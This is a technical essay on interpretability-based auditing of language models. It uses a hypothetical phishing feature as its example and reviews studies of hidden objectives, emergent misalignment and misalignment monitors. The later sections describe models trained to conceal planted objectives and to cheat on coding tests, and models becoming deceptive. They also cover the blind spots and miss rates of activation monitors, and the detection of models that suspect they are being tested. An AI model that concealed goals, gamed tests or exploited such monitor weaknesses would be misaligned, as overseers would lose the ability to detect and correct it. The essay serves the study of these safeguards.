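An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt affect each other and the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs in their study of harmful requests, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to compute them. To the cross-layer transcoder that stands in for the model's MLPs, they add "error nodes" for whatever it fails to reconstruct on that prompt. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning how much each token position reads from each of the others. Everything between one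 latent's output and the next latent's input is then linear, so the contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $w_{ij}$ adds up all the paths by which its output reaches the input of latent $j$. The contributions add up to the total input of latent $j$, which is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

Assume the phishing feature and its three constituents each have a matching latent. The table shows the graph for a stranger's urgent password request, before training and after three kinds of trigger drift. In the last column, the feature now depends only on the login request.

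| | Before | Lower threshold | Stronger constituents | Login request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of urgent tone | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Contribution of login request | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Contribution of unknown sender | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Total input | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Threshold | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Feature's value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A graph helps most in the case shown in the last column. The feature has the same value on this message as before, so an auditor who checks only activations on strong examples sees no change. A graph of this single message shows the new dependence.

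Lowering the threshold, by contrast, leaves all three contributions unchanged, so the auditor has to compare them with the margin by which the total exceeds the threshold. On a given message, the feature needs any constituent whose contribution is at least as large as the margin. Before training, the margin is 0.5 and each contribution is 1, so the feature needs all three. After the threshold falls, the margin is 1.5, and the feature still fires if any one constituent is missing. The same is true with the stronger constituents, where the margin is 1.4 and each contribution is 1.3. A graph that shows arrows between latents but not thresholds can't distinguish a conjunction from a feature that needs only two of the three.

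Graphs also can't explain missed cases directly, because they include only active latents. If the phishing feature fails to fire on a message, it doesn't appear in that message's graph, so the auditor has to compute its inputs separately.

An auditor can also read the weights $w_{ij}$ without reference to any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights harder to interpret than the graphs, because superposition creates many weights that don't reflect a meaningful connection. In a study of addition, they kept only the latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense. An auditor could similarly keep only the latents active on mail.

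### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. If that transcoder had no latent for unknown senders, the graph for a phishing message would show contributions of 1 each from urgency, the login request and an error node. The auditor would know that a third of the input was unexplained, but not that this third concerned the sender.

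Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that the graph can trace all the way back to the prompt. One of their example graphs has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output starts at an error node. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt are 0.78 and 0.37. Researchers also usually prune the graphs to make them readable, which removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

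Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information attention copied between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. This could easily matter for mail, where the sender's address is often far from the request. If an urgent tone made the model attend to the address, urgency would affect the phishing feature in a way the graph doesn't show. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add the result to the graphs.

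Even a complete graph describes a stand-in for the model, and a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the model's own. To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents in the real model and measured the effect on later ones. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes to activations in the model and the stand-in. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. We should therefore trust a graph more about what feeds the phishing feature from nearby layers than about how the feature affects the final answer.

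Auditors can run such checks on open models with free software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that produces the graphs and also lets users set latents to chosen values and observe the output.

### Steering, ablation and interchange interventions

To learn what later layers do with a feature, an auditor can change its value and see how the output changes. Ablation sets the feature to zero, while steering sets it to some other value or adds to it.

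Ablation is enough to detect the use drift described earlier, where fine-tuning redirected the phishing feature from a warning to a helpful reply. Before fine-tuning, ablating the feature lowers the warning score from 2 to 0. Afterwards, the warning score is 0 with or without ablation, and ablation lowers the score for the reply instead. Ablation can only test messages on which the feature is active. Steering works on any message, but researchers often set the feature to values far above those the network produces, as in the "make a bomb" experiment. The model's response to such values may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

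An interchange intervention avoids artificial values by copying the feature's value from one real message into the model's processing of another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make it central to a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a neural network. For the phishing feature, the algorithm might be:

1. Set $P = 1$ if the message has all three constituents, and $P = 0$ otherwise.
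2. Show a warning if $P = 1$.

The auditor picks a base message $x$ and a source message $x'$. In the algorithm, they run the base message but replace $P$ with its value from the source. In the network, they do the same with the phishing feature $m$. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the two outputs should match. Over a set $D$ of message pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches:

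$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, x') \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, y_{\text{network}}(x, x') = y_{\text{algorithm}}(x, x') \,\right]$$

This test can detect use drift that even ablation misses. Suppose the model originally gives each message a warning score of $4m$ and shows a warning if the score is positive. After fine-tuning, the later layers also read the unknown-sender feature $s$ directly, and the score becomes

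$$4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m + s - 1)$$

On a phishing message, $m = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, so the score is still 2. On every other message, $m = 0$, so the score is still 0. The feature fires on the same messages, at the same strength and in the same direction, and the model warns about the same messages. Ablating the feature removes the warning before and after fine-tuning. But if the auditor copies the value 0.5 into a colleague's message, where $s = 0$, the model shows a warning before fine-tuning and not after.

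Taking one message for each of the eight combinations of constituents gives 64 ordered pairs, including each message paired with itself.

| Pairs | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 100% | 94% |
| Swap should remove a warning | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Swap should add a warning | 7 | 100% | 43% |

Overall accuracy barely falls, because the swap shouldn't change the output in 50 of the pairs. An auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for swaps that should add a warning and swaps that should remove one.

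The change does not affect the model's current warnings. But if further training lowered the feature's threshold, the feature would fire on a colleague's urgent password request and the model would give no warning. An attribution graph might show a new path from the unknown sender to the warning, which would be a hint of the change. Steering would also reveal it if the auditor happened to try a normal value on messages from known senders.

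However, a swap can fail even when later layers use the feature the same way. Copying a phishing value into a message about lunch creates a combination the network never produces by itself, and that alone may make the network respond oddly.

The opposite swap can help show whether the network computed the merge at all. The auditor runs the network on a phishing message and, once it has computed $m$, replaces the three constituents with their values from a harmless message while keeping $m$ fixed. If the warning persists, the later layers probably rely on a separate merged feature, unless an earlier layer had already triggered the warning. If the "phishing" latent is only the sum of its constituents' directions, the auditor can't keep it fixed, because changing the constituents changes it too.

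### When the test finds a feature the network doesn't use

An auditor who doesn't know which direction to change can use distributed alignment search, which learns an alignment map that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. Training adjusts the map until swapping one coordinate has the effect the algorithm predicts. The search therefore optimises the same score that auditors use as evidence. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the score can be high even when the network doesn't use the feature, because the map can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. They call this combination a parasite feature.

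With a linear map, swapping the first coordinate has the effect

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction the map reads and $w$ the direction in which it writes. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 for British spelling and −1 for American spelling, and later layers ignore it. The second controls warnings, which appear when it is positive, and it is −1 on ordinary messages in either spelling. The map can read the first entry with $r = (1, 0)$ and write to both with $w = (1, 1)$. Swapping a British source into an American base then gives

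$$(-1, -1) + 2\,(1, 1) = (1, 1)$$

and a warning appears. Swapping in a source with the same spelling changes nothing. The swaps suggest that British spelling causes warnings, although the network never uses spelling.

A rotation, the usual kind of alignment map, has to read and write along the same direction. Along the diagonal, it would raise the second entry only from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to produce a warning. A rotation could succeed if the two spellings were further apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can find parasite features when the input groups are distinct enough and some direction controls the output, but that rotations need stricter conditions.

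Their first experiment used a rule that no competent model of English should follow. They trained maps on Pythia 1B to make a masculine subject lead to a singular verb ("is") and a feminine one to a plural verb ("are"), although every subject was singular. The maps rotated the activations and then applied a linear transformation to two coordinates. On new sentences, swapping one coordinate strongly affected the choice of verb, more than it did with a rotation alone. They repeated the experiment in two other models. On their logarithmic measure of the effect, the best layer of Qwen2 1.5B reached 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation, while GPT-2 Medium reached 2.46 and 2.53. An auditor therefore can't assume that using only a rotation avoids the problem.

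The second experiment is more worrying because a researcher might reasonably expect the feature to exist. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it could compute a "carry the one" feature and use it to increase the tens digit. Rotations had failed to find such a feature, but the more flexible map appeared to find one. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, using the same difference between sums with and without a carry. All of these maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Adding correctly doesn't require connecting a carry with a change of seven, so the high accuracy for a change of ten isn't good evidence of a real carry feature.

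They also removed the two dimensions that the carry map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% (± 0.13) after removing random pairs. This suggests the model hardly needs those dimensions. The evidence is weaker than that from the other maps, because the fall is slightly larger than the random variation and networks can compensate for missing parts.

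A third experiment used the topic of a sentence to control its sentiment. Llama judged whether reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive. The researchers swapped only whether the subject was entertainment or food, and this made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

To recognise a parasite, Sutter and colleagues moved activations across the map's two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. When a genuine feature distinguished singular from plural subjects, ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produced the matching verb. With the parasites, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. Ordinary British messages in the spelling example likewise lie in the region without warnings.

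Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. Makelov and colleagues had described similar illusions, in which an intervention uses a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind neural chunking) replied that using such a direction doesn't make an intervention misleading, because a real feature may lie partly along it. Sutter and colleagues object instead to combining two causally unrelated directions, but acknowledge that "unrelated" is hard to define in a deep network. They also note that a parasite doesn't rule out a real feature, which the network might represent nonlinearly.

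Parasite features are a particular problem in tests for drift. If fine-tuning disconnects the phishing feature from the warning and the auditor trains a new alignment map, the map may reconnect them and hide the change. If the auditor keeps the old map, direction drift can make it fail even though the model still uses the feature in the same way. It makes sense to try both maps and, as a control, to train others for absurd effects, such as making the phishing feature switch the model's reply to French. If the control maps work equally well, the original score is weak evidence that the phishing feature is connected to the warning.

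### Reading merges from the weights

An auditor could find the merge in the network's weights, without a dictionary or an alignment map. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, do this in small networks that learn logical formulas. In their theory, feature channel coding, each combination has a code, a set of neurons that all receive the same constituents. In one illustration, inputs 3 and 6 both have positive weights to neurons 4 and 10, each of which computes the conjunction $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$. Other combinations can share one of these neurons, but the interference stays small as long as the codes overlap only slightly.

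The researchers look for groups of inputs whose weights have the same pattern of positive signs. In networks trained on formulas that join several conjunctions with "or", they recovered the complete formula from the weights. They used no dictionary, so the merge must be in the network itself. But most of this evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer and known inputs. In a language model, a layer's inputs are features in superposition, which an auditor would first have to separate. Adler and colleagues propose doing this one layer at a time and describe their current results as preliminary.

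An auditor who checked only the signs would also miss the phishing feature's trigger drift. Lowering the threshold changes an offset from −2.5 to −1.5. Both are negative, so the auditor would need the actual numbers to detect the change.

Parameter decomposition has progressed further, to a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts:

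$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. The parts must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary on any given input. Removing the unnecessary parts, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

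These conditions make a false merge harder, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the network handles urgency and login requests separately, so that $W = p\,d_u^\top + q\,d_r^\top$, where $p$ and $q$ are its responses to the two features. The same matrix also splits into

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(d_u+d_r)^\top \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)(d_u-d_r)^\top$$

Both parts are needed when a message has only one feature, but one part is enough when it has both features at equal strength, because the second part then contributes nothing.

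| Message | Separate parts | Combined parts | Dictionary with a joint latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One feature | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A dictionary with enough latents can add a joint latent without needing more active latents for the other messages. In this simplified case, merging two features reduces the number of parts a parameter decomposition uses only if the features occur together more often than apart. Most urgent messages don't ask for login details, so a false merge of urgency and login requests is unlikely. For features that nearly always occur together, parameter decomposition could make the same mistake as a dictionary.

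The published results are consistent with this. Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than in transcoders, and parts that are about as easy to interpret. They also found a merge inside attention, where one part responds to some linking verbs (such as "is") and interacts with another part to detect "it" together with such a verb. As a proof of concept, they hand-edited the weights involved in predicting emotions. However, their model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and may well be too small to have a feature as abstract as phishing.

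### A proposal to bound what an audit ignores

All these methods leave something out, and none of them puts a bound on how much the omitted parts could matter. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda for finding such bounds. It draws on renormalisation, a set of techniques in physics for describing a system at a coarser scale while keeping the quantities of interest accurate. A suitable tool would return a reduced set of features, rank them by their effect on a chosen behaviour, and bound the effect of everything it left out.

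A coarse description of the phishing feature might include only the three constituents. If everything else could change the feature's total input by at most 0.4, a message with all three would have an input of at least 2.6 and always activate the feature, while a message with only two would have at most 2.4 and never activate it. The label would then be accurate on every message, including those nobody had tested. A hidden constituent that can add 1, such as a recent attack on the user's account, would violate the bound.

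Some of the components already exist. Auditors can vary the size of a dictionary, use the nested groups of a Matryoshka dictionary, or cluster and prune neurons. Kernel methods, which measure how similarly a network treats two inputs, can rank patterns by importance. Their theory, however, is best developed for idealised, extremely wide networks. Greenspan and colleagues argue that current interpretability tools can't guarantee anything about what they miss. They don't yet know which notion of scale suits a neural network, and they expect rigorous bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

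They also distinguish a strict bound from a probabilistic one, which they consider more achievable. The difference is important for rare features. Phishing messages make up 0.1% of the mail in the running example, so a probabilistic bound that holds for 99.9% of messages could fail on every phishing message.

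## What complete audits have found

The tests described so far start from a feature the auditor already has in mind. A complete audit has to find the right feature and then reach a true conclusion about the model. Researchers can check that conclusion only if they already know the answer, so most published audits examine models deliberately trained to misbehave.

### Blind audits of planted behaviours

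Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective called "reward-model sycophancy", which means aiming for whatever the scoring model used in training would rate highly. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing this objective identified it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the exercise. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe teams identifying the objective by inspecting active latents.

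This is good evidence that latents can lead an auditor to a hidden objective. But with four teams, several tools and one model, the exercise can't show how much the dictionary added. The teams also can't repeat it once they know the answer, so a follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, used language-model agents as auditors. It reported that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the same game. Reward-model sycophancy may well involve a merged feature, but an auditor could win without identifying any of its constituents, and the exercise didn't test whether a feature's meaning had changed.

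Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of the model, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model further, by one of two methods, to stop it from disclosing the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each combination of model and tool 16 times.

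| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Dictionaries gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, although they may have helped with one model that had a planted bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 ordinary audits and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in 130, and the researchers had 56 models to choose from. Still, latents for AI governance and criticism of government were active, and the agent followed them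 up by asking about AI policy, which suggests that the dictionary helped. The agent did better on the same model with three other tools, finding the bias 14 or 15 times.

The agent in this case found the bias without a merged feature. The dictionary had the topics as separate features, and the agent discovered by asking questions that the model combined them into a bias. Questioning failed in another audit, where the latents pointed to competitive programming but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed that the model was writing programs to pass particular test cases.

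The way the agent used the dictionary could also hide a conjunction. The agent saw latents from 50 generic prompts, but some planted behaviours appear only in special circumstances. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped with this behaviour. If the model had a merged feature for "Anthropic researcher asks for feedback", that feature would probably have been inactive on all 50 prompts. The dictionary was also out of date, because the company Goodfire had fitted it to Llama before anyone planted the behaviours. The results can't show which of these problems mattered most.

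### How the behaviour got there

A planted behaviour is useful for testing an audit only if the model really has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked this for 13 AuditBench models, using Qwen3 14B as the unmodified control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its margin over the control had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been partly right. This doesn't undermine the figures above, because they come from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

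The training method affects audit results even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and matched how often the quirk appeared across them. They then tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

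The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. Their success rate was only 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it, and 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into ordinary preference training, where it affected less than 2.5% of the examples. The models had about a billion parameters. The researchers left dictionaries out of the main comparison because they found "little valid signal" in them.

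Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that audits of planted behaviours are too easy. Training on a narrow set of unusual examples may leave traces that ordinary training doesn't. A phishing feature that forms gradually in ordinary training would probably be harder to find than one a researcher planted at the end. Each planted behaviour links a trigger to a reaction, much as the phishing feature is linked to its warning, but Szablewski and colleagues didn't examine whether the models computed a merged feature for the trigger.

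### The "toxic persona" latent

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies a behaviour that nobody had directly trained into the model. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. For example, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

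The researchers fitted a dictionary of 2.1 million latents to activations from the middle of the model, using text from its pretraining data. They then applied the same dictionary to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

1. They recorded every latent on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.
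3. They subtracted these latents' directions in the fine-tuned models to see whether the bad behaviour decreased.
4. They read the text that activated each latent most strongly.

The examples that activated latent 10 most strongly were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the latent also activated on role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Among the models in the study, the change in this "toxic persona" latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm.

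The toxic persona could be a merged feature, because it covers many kinds of bad character and bad advice. But the study didn't trace its components, and several related latents also contributed to the behaviour. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activation of latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice increased the activation of one for understatement.

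The latent shows trigger drift as defined here, since it is more active on the same questions after fine-tuning. But its label still helps to explain the model, which now answers as such a character might. Steering along the old direction had the expected effect before and after fine-tuning, so neither the direction nor its use can have changed completely. The phishing feature's average activity also rises when its threshold falls, even though its label stops fitting. Wang and colleagues could interpret the increase in their latent's activity because they already knew how the model's behaviour had changed.

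The later paper *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning also amplified persona latents in four open-weight models. It traced these latents to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. So the examples that activate a latent most strongly can help explain what it responds to, but they may not show what kind of training will increase its activity. The study would miss any feature that wasn't already in its dictionary.

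### Early warning or false alarm

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above 0% at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The researchers suggest that developers could use the latent to detect a problem before ordinary tests do.

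That is plausible, but the comparison is between models trained on different mixtures rather than early and late stages of one training run. The 5% models may have been misaligned in ways the 44 questions missed, or the latent may have raised a false alarm. A result from a model trained to cheat on coding tasks favours the first explanation. Its toxic persona latent was also more active and it scored 0% on the same questions, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

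Finding an unknown problem would be harder. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But an auditor would have to pick them out by reading labels, because the steering test works only for a known behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy because the bad behaviour was prominent and simple to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the old dictionary to remain useful. They suggest that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

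### A monitor built on seven trait directions

An auditor who knows which directions to watch can monitor a model without a dictionary. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, scaled to length one.

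They fixed these directions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they stopped every ten steps, ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, and calculated

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t$$

where $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average activation at step $k$, taken at the last token of each prompt. This gives seven numbers for each saved copy of the model. A separate statistical model, usually a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers.

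The researchers trained these predictors on copies of four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, made during fine-tuning on four datasets. They tested them on 468 copies made during fine-tuning on three other datasets. They counted a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 copies.

| Information given to the predictor | Type of predictor | Dangerous copies missed | False alarms |
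|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One "evil persona" direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Dictionary of 256 latents | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% |

To test whether the choice of traits mattered, Nghiem and colleagues repeated the random-forest test with seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality. This monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies, and one using random directions missed 43.9%. So the low miss rate with the original traits depends on more than having seven numbers, although the linear predictor's results show that the choice of predictor matters too.

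A further experiment compared training on dangerous advice about extreme sports with training on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers also moved the activations, in one model 72% as much as the dangerous advice did. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous copies and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones, so it was evidently detecting more than the amount of change.

However, the test datasets were not very different from the training ones. One of the three never made the models misaligned. The other two consisted of risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, and the training data included bad medical advice. When the researchers expanded the data and withheld all three harmful-advice datasets from training, the miss rate was 7.6%. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, it rose to 68.0%. The monitor needs training examples of dangerous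 fine-tuning, perhaps similar to the kind it is meant to detect.

The monitor also needs recalibration for new conditions. The main experiments used LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and when the researchers updated all the weights instead, the same monitor missed about 21.5% of dangerous copies. On a larger Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous copy until they retrained it on that model, after which it missed 16.4%. For models that were misaligned at the start, even recalibration didn't restore reliable detection. The monitor also gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same saved copy in 16, and afterwards in four.

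This approach avoids part of the labelling problem because it doesn't require "harmlessness" to keep the same meaning. The predictor only has to learn which combinations of movement accompany misbehaviour. Nghiem and colleagues advise reading the seven traits together instead of as separate measures. They didn't test whether any of the directions corresponds to a merged feature, so the monitor can raise an alarm without showing whether a feature's triggers, direction or use has changed.

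An average over 115 prompts is also a poor way to find rare changes. The phishing feature fires on 0.1% of messages before its threshold falls and on 0.5% afterwards. The chance that it never fires in a random sample of 115 messages is $0.999^{115} \approx 89\%$ before the change and $0.995^{115} \approx 56\%$ after it.

### Detection and discovery

The dictionary's poor result in the monitoring study is weak evidence against dictionaries in general, because 256 latents is very few. But it agrees with several reports from 2025 that dictionaries did no better than simple probes or failed to generalise. These reports came from a team at Google DeepMind, from Kantamneni and colleagues, and from a study of whether models represent a question as answerable.

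A probe might have the advantage because it can combine latents. Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for urgency, login requests and unknown senders, but none for phishing. No single latent can detect phishing, but a probe trained on labelled messages can add the three signals and apply a threshold of 2.5. If the network's own phishing feature changes its threshold, the three signals stay the same and the probe keeps working, so an auditor who relied on the probe wouldn't notice the change.

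Defenders of dictionaries reply that discovery and detection are different tasks, since a dictionary might suggest a property nobody had thought to probe for. The toxic persona study supports this reply because Wang and colleagues found that the dictionary gave them hypotheses they could test immediately.

Evidence from behaviours that nobody planted is less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected responses from models and had an agent edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's function had parameters named "max" and "min", which suggested a range the code didn't compute. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

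The researchers then asked other agents to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. Some agents saw only the original conversation. Others could also use a dictionary, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. With the dictionary, an agent could see the labels of the 15 most active latents at up to 32 tokens at a time. None of the tools improved the predictions for any of the three families of predictor.

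Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because narrow fine-tuning creates concepts that don't belong in the context. For example, if a model hides a secret word, a tool may detect that word in the model's activations although nobody has mentioned it. In natural cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The tools generally described both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them.

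This limitation matters for merged features. On an urgent request for a password, latents for urgency and login requests should both be active, so an auditor learns very little from seeing them. The auditor needs to know whether the model requires both, and prompt edits help answer that by testing one combination at a time. Agents in the study couldn't change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The study therefore shows that reading labels wasn't enough, but not whether intervening on latents would help.

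The researchers also questioned whether tools suggest hypotheses that people wouldn't otherwise consider. They examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone, so a tool that suggests a correct hypothesis hasn't necessarily saved the auditor any work. However, the sample is small and involves a different tool from a dictionary. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers, which might have influenced what they included.

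Developers nevertheless use interpretability tools on questions that are much harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards (reports published with new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic uses such tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, thinks about how its answer will be graded, or has negative emotions that it doesn't express. Anthropic mostly hedges these findings, which is reasonable because nobody has an independent answer to compare them with. A feature for "this is a test" could plausibly merge several clues that a situation is artificial. If so, a label checked on one set of tests might not fit the next.

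### An audit of a feature that changes

None of these audits planted a merged feature with known constituents, changed it through further training, and scored whether an auditor noticed. The blind audits have a known answer but don't examine a later change, while the toxic persona study and the trait monitor follow a change without known constituents. Fixed-SAE Track's planned synthetic benchmark could supply known features, but it focuses more on new features than on changes to merged ones.

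Such an experiment seems feasible with existing methods. Researchers could train a model to warn about messages only when all three phishing constituents are present, and use interchange interventions to confirm that it computes a merged feature. They could then train some copies to warn when any two are present, and train other copies for the same amount of time without changing the rule. Auditors would receive the original dictionary and the label "credential phishing", and predict which of the eight kinds of message now activate the feature in each copy.

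AuditBench's scoring would be too lenient for this purpose, because "the model warns about phishing" would be a reasonable guess both before and after the change. A score over all eight kinds of message could also mislead, because lowering the threshold affects only the three with exactly two constituents, and an auditor who assumed that nothing had changed would still be right about the other five. An evaluation should therefore score those three separately and report how often the auditor claims to see a change in the copies where the rule stayed the same.
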